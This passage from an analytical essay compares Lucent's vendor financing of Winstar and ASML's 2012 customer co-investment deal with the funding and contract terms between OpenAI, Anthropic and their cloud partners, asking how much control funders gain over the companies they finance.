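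These percentages seem to have done Winstar little harm. Lucent financed far more of other companies' equipment than it had to, and Rosenthal saw no evidence that Lucent ever imposed a surcharge. A fixed share also does not require a customer to buy more in total, so it cannot explain the unneeded orders that came later.

A less prominent subcontracting arrangement caused more trouble. Lucent did not yet have all the skills to build the network, so a Winstar subsidiary did much of the work as Lucent's subcontractor. Winstar borrowed money from Lucent to pay Lucent for the work, and Lucent then paid the subsidiary. About $325 million circulated this way between January 1999 and October 2000. The subcontract required Lucent to issue a written task order before each job, but the companies stopped using task orders after the first quarter of 1999. From then on, Winstar did the work first and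 relied on Lucent to pay without the paperwork.

In May 2000 Winstar borrowed $1.15 billion from a group of banks and used it, with other funds, to repay the $1.2 billion it owed Lucent. This could have made Winstar less dependent on its supplier, but Lucent wanted to keep a good customer and opened a second credit line at the same time, from which Winstar could borrow up to $1 billion at any one time.

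The new loan limited Winstar's capital spending to $1.3 billion a year. If Winstar's debt to Lucent passed $500 million, Lucent could issue a notice requiring Winstar to refinance the loan. Winstar also had to give Lucent any extra money it borrowed from the banks. If it defaulted on Lucent's loan, it would automatically be in default to the banks.

### Orders Winstar did not need

Lucent's sales staff needed orders before each quarter ended, and in the last month of a quarter Winstar bought on average eight times as much Lucent equipment as in other months. Some of this equipment never left Lucent's warehouses. Companies may count such a "bill and hold" sale as revenue if the customer asked the seller to store the goods, but Lucent itself wanted the arrangement and had Winstar's employees sign false letters to support it.

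Winstar bought about $706 million of goods from Lucent in 1999 and 2000, not counting one large software deal. At the end of March 2001, Lucent equipment worth about $256 million was still in warehouses. Buyers later paid roughly a penny on the dollar for it.

The software deal began with an unpaid bill. On 8 September 2000 Winstar billed Lucent $65.5 million for work done by its subsidiary. Ten days later, Lucent's sales team was planning to get $110 million to $115 million of orders from Winstar by the end of the month. According to an internal email, Winstar already had $87 million of equipment in its warehouses, and its executives insisted they were out of money. On 21 September Lucent told Winstar it would not pay the bill.

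Winstar's president replied that this would have "a major impact on our ability to help you this quarter". Lucent badly needed the orders, which gave Winstar some bargaining power of its own. Within a week Lucent agreed to pay, provided that Winstar signed a letter setting stricter conditions for future work.

On 29 September Winstar also agreed to buy $135 million of software from Lucent, which had first proposed $25 million less than nine days earlier. Winstar accepted the list price even though its contract entitled it to a discount, and less than $20 million of the software was of any value to it. The deal accounted for 26% of Lucent's profit that quarter. The quarter-end deals committed Winstar to about $212 million of purchases in total.

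Lucent later reversed the revenue from the software deal, reported the matter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and paid a fine. The SEC's notice *Court Enters Final Judgment Against David Ackerman* (2005) puts the misrecorded revenue at $125 million. The SEC had charged Ackerman, a Winstar executive, with aiding the fraud. In September 2000 he had told Winstar's president that Winstar needed little from Lucent but that he could do "some creative things" to get close to Lucent's target. Winstar's managers therefore took part in the scheme, though they had little money and Lucent was refusing to pay them.

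### How each payment led to new demands

The contracts changed little after May 2000, but Lucent gained influence every time Winstar needed money.

| Date | What Winstar wanted | What Lucent did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | Payment for its subsidiary's work | Said it would stop such payments | Lucent paid after Winstar promised to negotiate new terms |
| September 2000 | $65.5 million for similar work | Refused, then set new conditions while seeking orders | Lucent paid, and Winstar committed to $212 million of purchases |
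| November 2000 | To keep all or half of a $200 million loan from Siemens | Demanded all of it and threatened to stop lending | Winstar paid Lucent $188.2 million on 7 December |
| December 2000 | A draw of $62.3 million | Planned to renegotiate the whole relationship in January | Lucent paid |
| March 2001 | A draw of $62 million | Refused, citing the missing task order | Winstar filed for bankruptcy on 18 April |

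The quarter-end orders had pushed Winstar's debt past $500 million, so Lucent could issue the refinancing notice. It drafted one in October. A November memo listed the chance to renegotiate the loan terms as one advantage of the notice but warned that the news might deter new investors, and Lucent decided to wait.

Siemens, a German competitor of Lucent, had meanwhile agreed to lend Winstar $200 million through the banks. Winstar's contract required it to pass this money on to Lucent, and Lucent refused to let it keep any. Lucent also wanted a written repayment schedule, although repayments were not due to start until 2005. When Winstar hesitated, Lucent suspended talks on taking over the construction work, then threatened to stop lending altogether. Winstar gave in, although Rosenthal found that Lucent could not have stopped lending without breaking the credit agreement.

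On the day Winstar paid, private investors put another $270 million into the company. Rosenthal concluded that Lucent had held back the refinancing notice so that the Siemens loan and this investment would go ahead. Siemens and the investors therefore put in money without a warning Lucent could have given.

In December, Lucent's vice chairman told colleagues that the company had no real option to deny Winstar's latest draw. He said that "we can make their lives miserable for a couple of days", but that Winstar had an open credit line and Lucent had to change that.

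In February 2001 Winstar expected to struggle to last until the end of March, when it hoped that about $60 million from Lucent would keep it going briefly. Lucent refused to pay, citing the lack of a task order. Rosenthal called this a ruse because Lucent had paid without one for two years. In April Winstar missed about $75 million in interest payments, filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion, as Gregson (2001) reported in *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing*. Lucent told the press that it had given Winstar several payment extensions, according to Tech Monitor.

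The refusal probably affected when Winstar went bankrupt more than whether it did. Rosenthal accepted an estimate that Winstar's debts exceeded its assets by about $1.6 billion in December 2000, although Lucent's expert thought the company was still solvent. The $62 million would have covered less than a month of losses at Winstar's 2000 rate. An earlier ruling had barred wider damages, so the court did not have to decide whether Lucent had caused the bankruptcy. It ordered Lucent to pay the bill, which came to about $56 million after a deduction.

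### Why the courts treated Lucent as an insider

A separate legal question was whether the $188.2 million that Winstar had paid Lucent in December could be recovered. In a US bankruptcy, a trustee gathers the failed company's assets for its creditors. The trustee can take back some debt payments that the company made while insolvent, so that one creditor does not gain at the others' expense. The rule normally covers only payments made in the 90 days before the filing, but it covers a full year if the creditor was an insider. Winstar had paid Lucent 132 days before it filed, so recovery depended on whether Lucent was an insider.

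The law's list of insiders includes directors, officers and any "person in control" of the company, but courts can recognise others. Lucent did not own a majority of Winstar or control its board. It argued that an insider must manage the company's daily business, as a director or officer does. Lucent said it had only used its stronger bargaining position to sell Winstar as much as Winstar would take. It also said that Winstar's managers had chosen to stay on good terms with their main supplier, and that the contract entitled Lucent to the Siemens money anyway. Lucent pointed out that it had made concessions, such as financing other companies' equipment and paying the subsidiary in a way that suited Winstar's accounts.

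Sloviter agreed that a "person in control" must have actual control or something very close to it. But the list of insiders also includes relatives of directors and officers, who may control nothing, so not every insider needs control. For a creditor not on the list, the court asked whether it had a close relationship with the company, and whether anything beyond that closeness suggested that the two were not dealing at arm's length, as independent companies each acting in its own interest.

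Lucent met this test because it could make Winstar buy things against Winstar's own interest. Sloviter contrasted this with an earlier case in which a bank demanded a mortgage from a borrower it could have shut down for refusing. That bank had used its power only to protect its own loan, as lenders may. By this reasoning, Lucent might not have become an insider if it had only insisted on the Siemens money and had not also made Winstar place orders it didn't need.

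The appeals court upheld the order to return the $188.2 million. It also ranked Lucent's remaining claims behind those of Winstar's other creditors, but reversed a ruling that had put them behind some shareholders too. The 2005 judgment, including the unpaid bill, came to $244 million, and CFO reported that Lucent would take a $300 million charge to cover the judgment, interest and other costs.

The insider test is narrower than agenda control, because a funder can decide what a firm works on without making it act against its own interest. The test also did not help Winstar while it was in business. The appeals court ruled nearly eight years after the bankruptcy, and the money was for Winstar's creditors. The risk of such a judgment may restrain some suppliers, but mainly those that expect their customer to fail soon.

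### Terms that might have protected Winstar

Lucent had already promised to fund Winstar, and the promise had some effect. Emails from December 2000 show that Lucent's executives wanted to refuse payment but paid after consulting their lawyers. In March they refused, citing the missing task order. Automatic payments would have removed that excuse, because there would have been no paperwork to dispute. But Winstar needed the money within days and could only sue for it afterwards, so even a perfectly clear contract would not have stopped a lender willing to break it.

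Winstar would presumably have been safer with the money in advance, as Septerna was, but Lucent never offered that. A supplier would be unlikely to give $2 billion up front to a company losing hundreds of millions a year. Lenders also have good reasons to keep some discretion. eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent* describes Jato, an internet provider to which Lucent had lent money for a plan to serve 14 markets. When Jato decided to expand to 50, Lucent would not lend more unless Jato first raised substantial money from shareholders. Jato ran out of cash, but its former chief executive did not blame Lucent.

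Winstar bought plenty of equipment from companies other than Lucent and found a second lender in Siemens, but this was not enough to protect it. The loan terms sent the Siemens money straight to Lucent. Keeping even half would have given Winstar $100 million, more than the interest it failed to pay in April. It might well have spent the money by then, so it is uncertain whether removing that requirement would have helped.

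The evidence is strongest for tying orders to demand, because so much of the equipment sat unused. Winstar normally did internal studies before this kind of purchase but skipped them for the software deal. A rule limiting orders to what its building plans required would have prevented most of that deal.

Someone would still have had to enforce the rule. The credit agreement already limited Winstar's capital spending, and Lucent avoided the limit by letting Winstar pay for the software the following year. A supplier has little reason to enforce a limit on its own sales. The banks, or directors who had no part in the negotiations with Lucent, might have enforced it better, but neither company tried this.

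## ASML and the customers that bought its shares in 2012

In 2012 the Dutch company ASML invited its largest customers to pay for research and buy its shares. Intel, TSMC and Samsung, three rivals among the world's biggest chipmakers, accepted. Unlike Winstar, whose need for the next loan gave Lucent a hold over it, ASML was under no pressure to raise money. It designed the deal so that the three companies could finance its work without directing it.

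### What ASML makes and what its customers wanted

ASML builds lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A machine shines light through a mask with the pattern for one layer of a chip and projects a reduced image onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The factory repeats this for each layer. According to ASML's *Annual Report 2012*, the company sold 170 machines that year at an average price of €22.4 million.

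ASML's customers wanted two improvements. One was extreme ultraviolet lithography, or EUV. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines, and EUV has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best machines then in mass production. On those machines, chipmakers could print the finest patterns only by processing the same layer several times, which was slow and expensive. But EUV machines were very hard to build, because they make their light from tin plasma, guide it with mirrors instead of lenses, and have to work in a vacuum.

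The other improvement was a larger wafer, 450 millimetres across instead of 300, with 2.25 times the area and so room for more than twice as many chips. When ASML (2012) announced the programme, Intel's chief operating officer, Brian Krzanich, said larger wafers could effectively double a factory's capacity "for only a fraction of the cost".

ASML had less to gain from larger wafers than its customers did. Its machines expose a wafer one small area at a time, so a bigger wafer takes longer. It would also have had to redesign every machine it sold except the EUV ones. Equipment makers had paid for the previous change in wafer size, according to SemiWiki, a trade website. ASML could have spent heavily on this one only for its customers to change their minds. It told investors that it did not need the customers' cash but wanted those customers to share the risk and the reward. Intel (2012) hoped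 the funding would bring larger wafers and EUV forward by up to two years.

### The price of the shares and the research

| Investor | Stake in ASML | Paid for shares | Research funding, 2013 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | About €2.5 billion | €553 million for larger wafers, €276 million for EUV |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |
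| Total | 23% | €3.85 billion | €1.38 billion |

ASML passed all the money from the shares on to its other shareholders, so only the €1.38 billion supported its work. That still came to about €276 million a year, nearly half of what ASML spent on research and development in 2012.

The shares gave the customers a reason to fund research whose results their competitors could also buy, because they would profit as shareholders if the research made ASML more valuable. A customer could buy shares only if it funded research, and no later investor could get more shares per euro of funding than Intel. Intel paid €39.91 a share, and by the end of 2012 the price was €48. Intel's paper gain was around €500 million, almost as much as it had promised for research on larger wafers.

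### Shares without ordinary votes

Dutch foundations held the customers' ASML shares and gave each customer depositary receipts, which are certificates that carry the financial benefits of a share. Nobody could vote these shares at ordinary shareholder meetings. Some corporate investors also hold non-voting stakes in Anthropic, though a company can create such stakes without a foundation.

ASML (2012) listed the exceptions that let Intel vote in a filing about Intel's contracts. They covered very large share issues or buybacks, closing the company, any merger or sale that would change the nature of the business, and changes to the company's articles that would harm Intel's shares in particular. These exceptions protected the value of Intel's investment without giving it a say over who ran ASML or what ASML built. Sanofi, by contrast, had to vote its Regeneron shares for the board's candidates.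 ASML's directors gained no such bloc of votes from their investors, which was probably better for the other shareholders.

If another company bid for or acquired at least 20% of ASML, Intel regained its votes and was released from the standstill, which otherwise kept it below 19.9% for six years. ASML therefore had less protection against Intel when a third party threatened to take it over. Intel presumably insisted on this because a competitor that owned ASML could have cut off Intel's supply of machines.

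The voting rules also had a gap, because Intel could buy more shares on the market and keep up to 4.99% of ASML outside the foundation, with full votes. The standstill allowed it to buy another 4.9%, which would have carried about 6% of the votes at an ordinary meeting, giving Intel some influence but nowhere near control.

The customers promised not to sell their shares for two and a half years without ASML's consent. After that, Intel could sell no more than 4% of ASML on the stock exchange in any six months, apart from large negotiated sales. It also faced limits on selling to some of ASML's competitors and customers, and it could not publicly support a hostile bid for ASML except in limited circumstances.

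ASML also had a defence against takeover through a separate foundation, which had an option to buy preference shares that would have halved everyone else's voting power. A hostile buyer would therefore have struggled even if the customers had held ordinary shares. The restrictions on the customers' shares probably mattered more for reassuring other customers that Intel did not run the company.

### Research money that Intel could not withhold

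A shareholder without votes can still direct a company by threatening to stop funding it. ASML's *450mm NRE Funding Agreement* (2012), which covered Intel's €553 million in funding, gave Intel very little opportunity to do so.

ASML had "sole control" of the project and owned everything it invented. It promised commercially reasonable efforts but no particular result, and it could change the spending forecast at any time. Intel had to pay at the start of each quarter. Once a year, Intel could send an independent auditor, but only to check how much ASML had spent.

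Intel could end the contract on 30 days' notice only if it paid everything it still owed. Leaving would have saved it no money, so a threat to leave would have put little pressure on ASML.

The contract also covered the possibility that ASML would drop its work on larger wafers, the project Intel cared about most. If ASML reasonably decided that the wafers were technically infeasible or that too few customers wanted them, the two companies would look for another project to fund. If they could not agree on one, Intel still had to pay, provided that ASML's total research spending stayed above a set level.

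Intel had more influence as a buyer. In a separate commercial agreement, it committed to order a set number of machines of both kinds, and ASML offered discounts in return. ASML was free to manage the research as it chose, but it owed Intel further credits if it missed certain delivery dates. It also agreed, subject to conditions, to install enough capacity to meet Intel's forecast demand for large-wafer machines until 2022.

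### Open access to the results

ASML promised to make the results available to every chipmaker without restrictions. The funding contract contained the same commitment and stated that Intel's purpose was to make the machines available to itself and "the whole industry".

Open access to EUV removed one of the main reasons for a funder to seek control. Gilead wanted exclusive rights to sell Galapagos's drugs. Intel could not keep EUV from TSMC however much it paid, so it would have gained little by taking charge of the research. Open access also protected ASML's sales. Customers in Taiwan, where TSMC is based, accounted for 31% of ASML's revenue in 2012, so ASML could hardly have afforded to offer Intel exclusivity.

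A funder can still gain an advantage from open research if the technology suits it better than its competitors. Shang-Yi Chiang, TSMC's former head of research and development, gives an example in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), where he calls the move to larger wafers a game in which big companies squeeze out small ones. If the industry moved to larger wafers, equipment makers would put their newest technology only into machines for that size. Smaller chipmakers would be free to buy those machines but could not use them profitably, because they would have to pay for huge factories they could not fill. Otherwise, they would have to make do with older equipment.

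### How Intel lost the larger wafers

TSMC had supported larger wafers when its main competitors were smaller companies. By early 2013 Chiang was worried about Intel and Samsung, which were both bigger than TSMC. TSMC had about 6,000 research engineers, and he guessed that Intel had 8,000. If the move to larger wafers took up 3,000 engineers at each company, TSMC would have 3,000 left for other work and Intel would have 5,000. The number of engineers TSMC had available would fall from three-quarters of Intel's to three-fifths.

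Chiang says he put this to Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, in about March 2013. Chang held at least ten meetings on the subject and had Chiang consult equipment makers. All those who agreed to talk opposed the change. In July, ASML arranged a private meeting in San Francisco for its three investors. Bill Holt, Intel's head of manufacturing, urged everyone to contribute to larger wafers. Chiang replied that TSMC's priority was advanced technology, Samsung's representatives said nothing, and Holt left angry.

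That November ASML paused the project "following our customers' decision", according to its 2013 annual report. It moved the staff to other work, much of it similar, and said it could restart the project if demand returned. In early 2014 it was still discussing with Intel which projects the €553 million should support instead.

Chiang told this story nine years later and had reason to see TSMC's part as decisive. SemiWiki reports that Intel pulled back in 2014 because its factories were underused and a new one stood empty, so Intel might have given up anyway. Van Gerven accepts Chiang's explanation in *TSMC pulled the plug on 450-mm wafers for fear of Intel*, over the usual ones about cost and the difficulty of developing EUV at the same time. The timing partly supports Chiang's account, because ASML stopped after the July meeting but before Intel's reported retreat. Weak demand at Intel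 and opposition from TSMC could both have contributed.

In either case, Intel could not get its way by being the largest investor, although it had supplied 60% of the research money and owned nearly two-thirds of the customers' combined stake. TSMC's leverage came from its orders, which ASML needed to make the new machines worthwhile. TSMC could have refused to buy them even if it had owned no shares, and the shares it did own carried no vote on the matter. The programme's main contribution was perhaps that it didn't bind ASML to Intel before the other customers had decided.

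As a group, ASML's customers influenced its agenda. ASML dropped a major project because they no longer wanted it, as most suppliers would. But they had less control over ASML than Ciba-Geigy had over ALZA, because no single customer could impose its choice and ASML kept the staff, the inventions and its claim to the money.

### The arrival of EUV

The EUV research continued, with €276 million from each of the three customers, but more slowly than ASML had planned. In 2012 ASML aimed to ship up to 11 of its new EUV machines during 2013. It had shipped three by the time it reported its 2013 results. Chipmakers had meanwhile postponed their decisions on using EUV by six to nine months, according to *Key decisions on EUV introduction delayed* (2013).

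The light source was the main obstacle. In May 2013 ASML completed its purchase of Cymer, the American company developing it, because ASML believed Cymer could not afford to finish the work alone. ASML (2012) said that the customers' programme made this purchase easier. The customers that had invested in ASML, however, could not take it over.

ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality* records that chipmakers began using EUV in high-volume production in 2019. ASML had promised the technology for the second half of the decade in its original announcement, so it only just met its target. It is hard to know how much later EUV would have arrived without the programme, since ASML was already developing it and had the cash to continue.

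Under open access, TSMC and Samsung were among the first to use EUV in volume, while Intel, which had paid ASML the most, did not do so until 2023. The delay was due to Intel's own decisions about when to adopt the machines, not to ASML. But a funder considering similar terms would have to accept that its competitors might benefit first.

The customers' promises not to sell expired in March and April 2015, and all three have since sold their shares. The sales took no technology or research money away from ASML.

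### Why ASML could get these terms

ASML made a profit of €1.15 billion in 2012 and ended the year with about €2.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could have refused the customers' money and carried on, perhaps without the larger wafers. ALZA, which was almost out of cash, could not have asked Ciba-Geigy to accept non-voting shares and promise to pay even if the project ended. The ASML deal shows that a company can get terms that protect its independence, but ASML got them partly because it was already independent.

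The customers also had few alternatives. Nikon and Canon sold competing machines, but only ASML went on to supply EUV machines for mass production. ASML needed its customers too, since the largest accounted for 26% of its sales in 2012 and 39% in 2013. A customer of that size could seriously hurt ASML by delaying orders, but it would also delay its own new chips.

The most important difference from Winstar is that ASML took money from its customers, not from a supplier. The supplier it relied on most was the German company Zeiss, its only source of lenses, and ASML warned shareholders that it would effectively have to close if Zeiss stopped making them for long. Zeiss was not part of the programme. If it had been the investor, a foundation and a ban on voting would have protected ASML much less, because Zeiss could have pressured it by withholding lenses.

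## OpenAI, Anthropic and their cloud partners compared with the precedents

OpenAI and Anthropic take money from the companies they depend on, whereas ASML depended on Zeiss for its lenses but took no money from it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent the two labs computing power, invest in them, resell their models and train competing models.

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, ordered the five companies involved to explain Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports what its staff learned from documents dated up to September 2024. The staff often describe a contract term without naming the companies that agreed to it, to protect trade secrets.

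### Terms in the early contracts

The labs had to spend much of their partners' money with the partners themselves. Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon over five years, as much as Amazon had invested by then, and at least $3 billion with Google, slightly more than Google had invested. Lucent's loans to Winstar also financed Lucent's own sales, but a cloud company takes less risk than Lucent did. Someone at one cloud company told colleagues that if its lab ran out of money, the company could use the equipment itself or rent it to others. That option also gives the company less reason to keep a struggling lab alive.

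At least one cloud company's executives could consult with or advise its partner lab, and at least one company received advance notice of important decisions. The FTC redacted the subjects on which one company had a right to give its views. Some companies used these rights much more than others, so a right to consult might mean an occasional meeting or real influence.

In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a model on its own service before the model was available on the partner's cloud, or keep substantially better models for its own customers. Such a parity rule stops the lab from using early access to win customers away from its partner. The lab can still comply by not releasing a model at all. But the rule could hinder a cautious release, in which the lab first tries a model on its own service, where it can presumably watch for problems most easily.

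Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to the lab's models and training methods, and in some cases the right to test or sell them. One cloud company saw its alliance as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. In at least one partnership, employees could spend most of their time inside the other company. One company called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. One cloud company had access to weekly revenue data, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Patents and trade secrets protect a start-up against copying, but they are little help if it has agreed by contract to share what it knows.

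### How OpenAI loosened its ties to Microsoft

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI had to move its work to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. According to the FTC, changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later. Leaving Azure could have taken just as long.

Groza's Stanford Law School article *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga* follows the two companies' relationship up to March 2025. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment of up to $10 billion and began building OpenAI's models into its own products. Microsoft had no formal right to govern OpenAI. When OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft agreed to hire him and other employees, then pressed the board to reinstate him. Altman returned, most of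 the directors left, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board.

Microsoft was in a strong position because it could have carried on without OpenAI. It owned the computers, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time that "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", though he may have exaggerated to reassure Microsoft's customers. A drug company that leaves an alliance with the technology often still needs the original researchers, but Microsoft had already offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. Pressure from others, such as OpenAI's employees, may have mattered as much as Microsoft's.

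The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and decided in March 2025 that it did not amount to a merger. The decision did not establish that OpenAI was independent, because the test in merger law is whether one company has acquired control of another, and influence can fall short of control. According to the authority's summary, which Groza quotes, Microsoft had acknowledged that it "held the ability to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019". The authority had also seen a reasonable chance that Microsoft's control had increased, because of Microsoft's possible role in Altman's return. The two companies had changed their relationship considerably by the time the authority decided.

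OpenAI began using Oracle's data centres in June 2024, under an exception to Microsoft's exclusivity, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced exclusivity on new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere only after offering Microsoft the business. On the same day OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres with other partners. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, reports that OpenAI signed an $11.9 billion contract with the cloud company CoreWeave in March and a deal with Google in June. The right of first refusal evidently did not deter other suppliers, although such rights sometimes do. Microsoft gave up the right in October 2025.

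Microsoft gave up its say over OpenAI's other suppliers in exchange for a large order. In the October restructuring, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of computing power from Azure, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). A further revision in April 2026 made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive and let OpenAI use any cloud provider. An OpenAI memo that month said Microsoft had held the company back. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but the complaint fits the direction of the earlier changes.

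This sequence resembles the renegotiations that followed biotech deals signed in weak markets, since OpenAI got better terms once it had more alternatives. Microsoft's shortage of computing capacity also contributed. The company told investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity". Groza cites commentators who thought the shortage had caused tension and that Microsoft's investors had to press it to accept the Oracle deal. As an exclusive supplier that could not meet demand, Microsoft had to either let OpenAI go elsewhere or hold back a company in which it had invested billions. OpenAI's success therefore explains only part of its new freedom, and a partner with spare capacity might have resisted for longer.

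By November 2026, AIStockWire had counted $730 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle. Microsoft accounted for about a third of the total. OpenAI has not filed to sell shares to the public, and the cancellation terms of most of these contracts are unknown, so outsiders cannot tell what it would cost OpenAI to leave one of its several suppliers.

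### Anthropic's partners and their rights

Far more is public about Anthropic because it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. A company needs this document before it can sell shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic amended the filing twice in the first half of November.

Anthropic's cloud partners own a large part of the company but can rarely vote, because their class of stock generally carries no votes. After the share offering, Amazon is expected to own 14.7% and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). The seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors.

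The trust has less power than this suggests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it would run the company only after enough founders had left. Amazon and Google, however, cannot overrule it. Anthropic's founders will have a majority of the votes, so no investor could outvote them on general matters even by buying every share on the market. Regeneron's founders had about a fifth of the votes and needed a standstill agreement to keep Sanofi from buying control.

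Contracts also limit Amazon to 12% of Anthropic and Google to 14.99%, but these limits are weaker than a standstill. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that each investor can waive its own limit. By contrast, only Regeneron could have released Sanofi from its standstill. The projected stake of 14.7% is above Amazon's limit, although the two percentages may be measured differently. Because the investors can waive these limits, the limits protect them, perhaps for accounting or regulatory reasons, more than they protect Anthropic.

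The partners' remaining payments depend on conditions. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Anthropic can ask for more until the end of 2030. Zinner puts the further amount at up to $20 billion, while Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, puts it at $30 billion. Google can defer part of this money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which Anthropic says it has exceeded in the past. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and capacity figures in the public contracts, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding they are.

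Anthropic owes its partners much more than they have promised it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the amended filing commits the company to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. The payments are due only as the suppliers deliver. Spread evenly until the contracts end, between 2033 and 2036, they would be about $37 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so the minimum payments would take a little over half of it.

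Except for some undelivered parts of the Microsoft contract, Anthropic can end these three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. A contract with SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion is easier to leave, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027. That protects Anthropic if it needs less capacity, but SpaceXAI, which is expected to receive $3.1 billion a month, could also withdraw within three months.

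The chip maker Nvidia also committed $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, and Microsoft committed $5 billion, according to Fortune (2026). By Barnett's count, Nvidia invested in 61 AI companies between July 2019 and December 2025, including the model developers Cohere and Mistral, and its competitor AMD invested in 25. A chip maker with stakes in many competing labs has little reason to choose one lab's research projects, but it has more reason to influence which chips the labs use, because software written for one company's chips often will not run on another's.

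Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest to Winstar's. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent on its chips. Anthropic can never draw the money in cash or use the credit to buy from anyone else. Broadcom adds 9% interest to the debt, and the rate rises to 13% during a breach. But the credit covers rent on equipment that Anthropic has leased, not orders that a salesperson needs to close by the end of a quarter, and nothing in the published terms suggests that Broadcom has pushed Anthropic to take chips it doesn't want.

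| Test | OpenAI and Microsoft | Anthropic and its cloud partners |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the projects? | OpenAI. Microsoft has no board seat but influenced who ran the company in 2023 | Anthropic. Founders hold most votes and a trust elects most directors |
| Who may use the technology? | OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's licence has been non-exclusive since April 2026 | Partners resell the models. The full extent of their access is not public |
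| Who can veto other partners or funding? | Microsoft could limit OpenAI's choice of cloud until October 2025 | Anthropic buys from several competing suppliers |
| Can the lab leave or refuse a takeover? | It can use other clouds but has promised Azure $250 billion | Founders can refuse a takeover. Anthropic owes three suppliers $276 billion |

Both labs do better on these tests than ALZA or Galapagos did, and OpenAI does much better than it did in 2019. They do worst on the second test. Under the terms that Barnett describes, Microsoft's licence ran until 2030 and covered OpenAI's technology in general, except anything that counted as "artificial general intelligence". That was about as broad as Gilead's options on Galapagos's whole pipeline, but Microsoft did not have to pay a fee for each product it chose.

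### Lock-in or a division of labour

FTC staff worry that these partnerships will turn labs into long-term customers that cannot easily leave. They point to spending commitments, exclusivity and the cost of moving to other chips. They also doubt that a lab could get the money and computing power without accepting the other terms. The staff did not do a full economic analysis, and they mostly describe possible effects of the terms rather than observed ones.

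Barnett, a law professor, thinks competition regulators are trying to prevent harms that have not happened. He sees the partnerships as a sensible division of labour, in which large companies supply capital and data centres and the labs supply inventions. He argues that training a leading model is so expensive, and the return so uncertain, that venture capital funds might not have paid for it. Critics would have to show that some other arrangement could have financed OpenAI as quickly. Barnett also argues that Microsoft cannot be locking up OpenAI if OpenAI buys from Microsoft's competitors, licenses its chatbot to Apple and sells its own business products for less than Microsoft charges.

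The price cuts are good evidence that OpenAI makes its own commercial decisions, because a firm under Microsoft's direction would be unlikely to undercut Microsoft. In December 2025, OpenAI had about 75% of the US chatbot market, compared with 9% for Microsoft's Copilot. OpenAI's freedom to choose other clouds also resolves much of what the FTC wrote about exclusivity, since the FTC's documents predate the main changes.

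However, Barnett's argument supports the FTC's on one important point. If only a few very large companies can finance a frontier lab, the lab has few alternatives, and in the hold-up model a firm with few alternatives gets worse terms. Spending commitments have also grown as exclusivity has weakened. Anthropic can now add suppliers but must keep paying its existing ones, and its minimum spending commitment to Amazon has risen from $4 billion over five years to $110 billion over about ten.

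A division of labour explains why a lab would want a partner, but not why their contract contains any particular term. ASML's customers funded its research without receiving exclusive rights, though ASML had enough cash to turn down a deal that required them. OpenAI perhaps could not have raised $1 billion in 2019 without offering exclusivity, but by 2025 its partnership with Microsoft could evidently continue without it.

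Groza takes a position between the two and supports it with the finding that better-connected biotech firms grew faster in the 1990s. Four of the eight most valuable firms in 1994 were also among the eleven that collaborated most in research. Alliances can spread knowledge and let small firms use equipment they could not afford. They may also make mergers less likely, because a company that can already use its partner's assets has less reason to buy the partner. Groza therefore thinks that, as well as asking whether one company controls the other, regulators should ask how a partnership is designed, above all whether it is exclusive and whether other start-ups can get similar deals.

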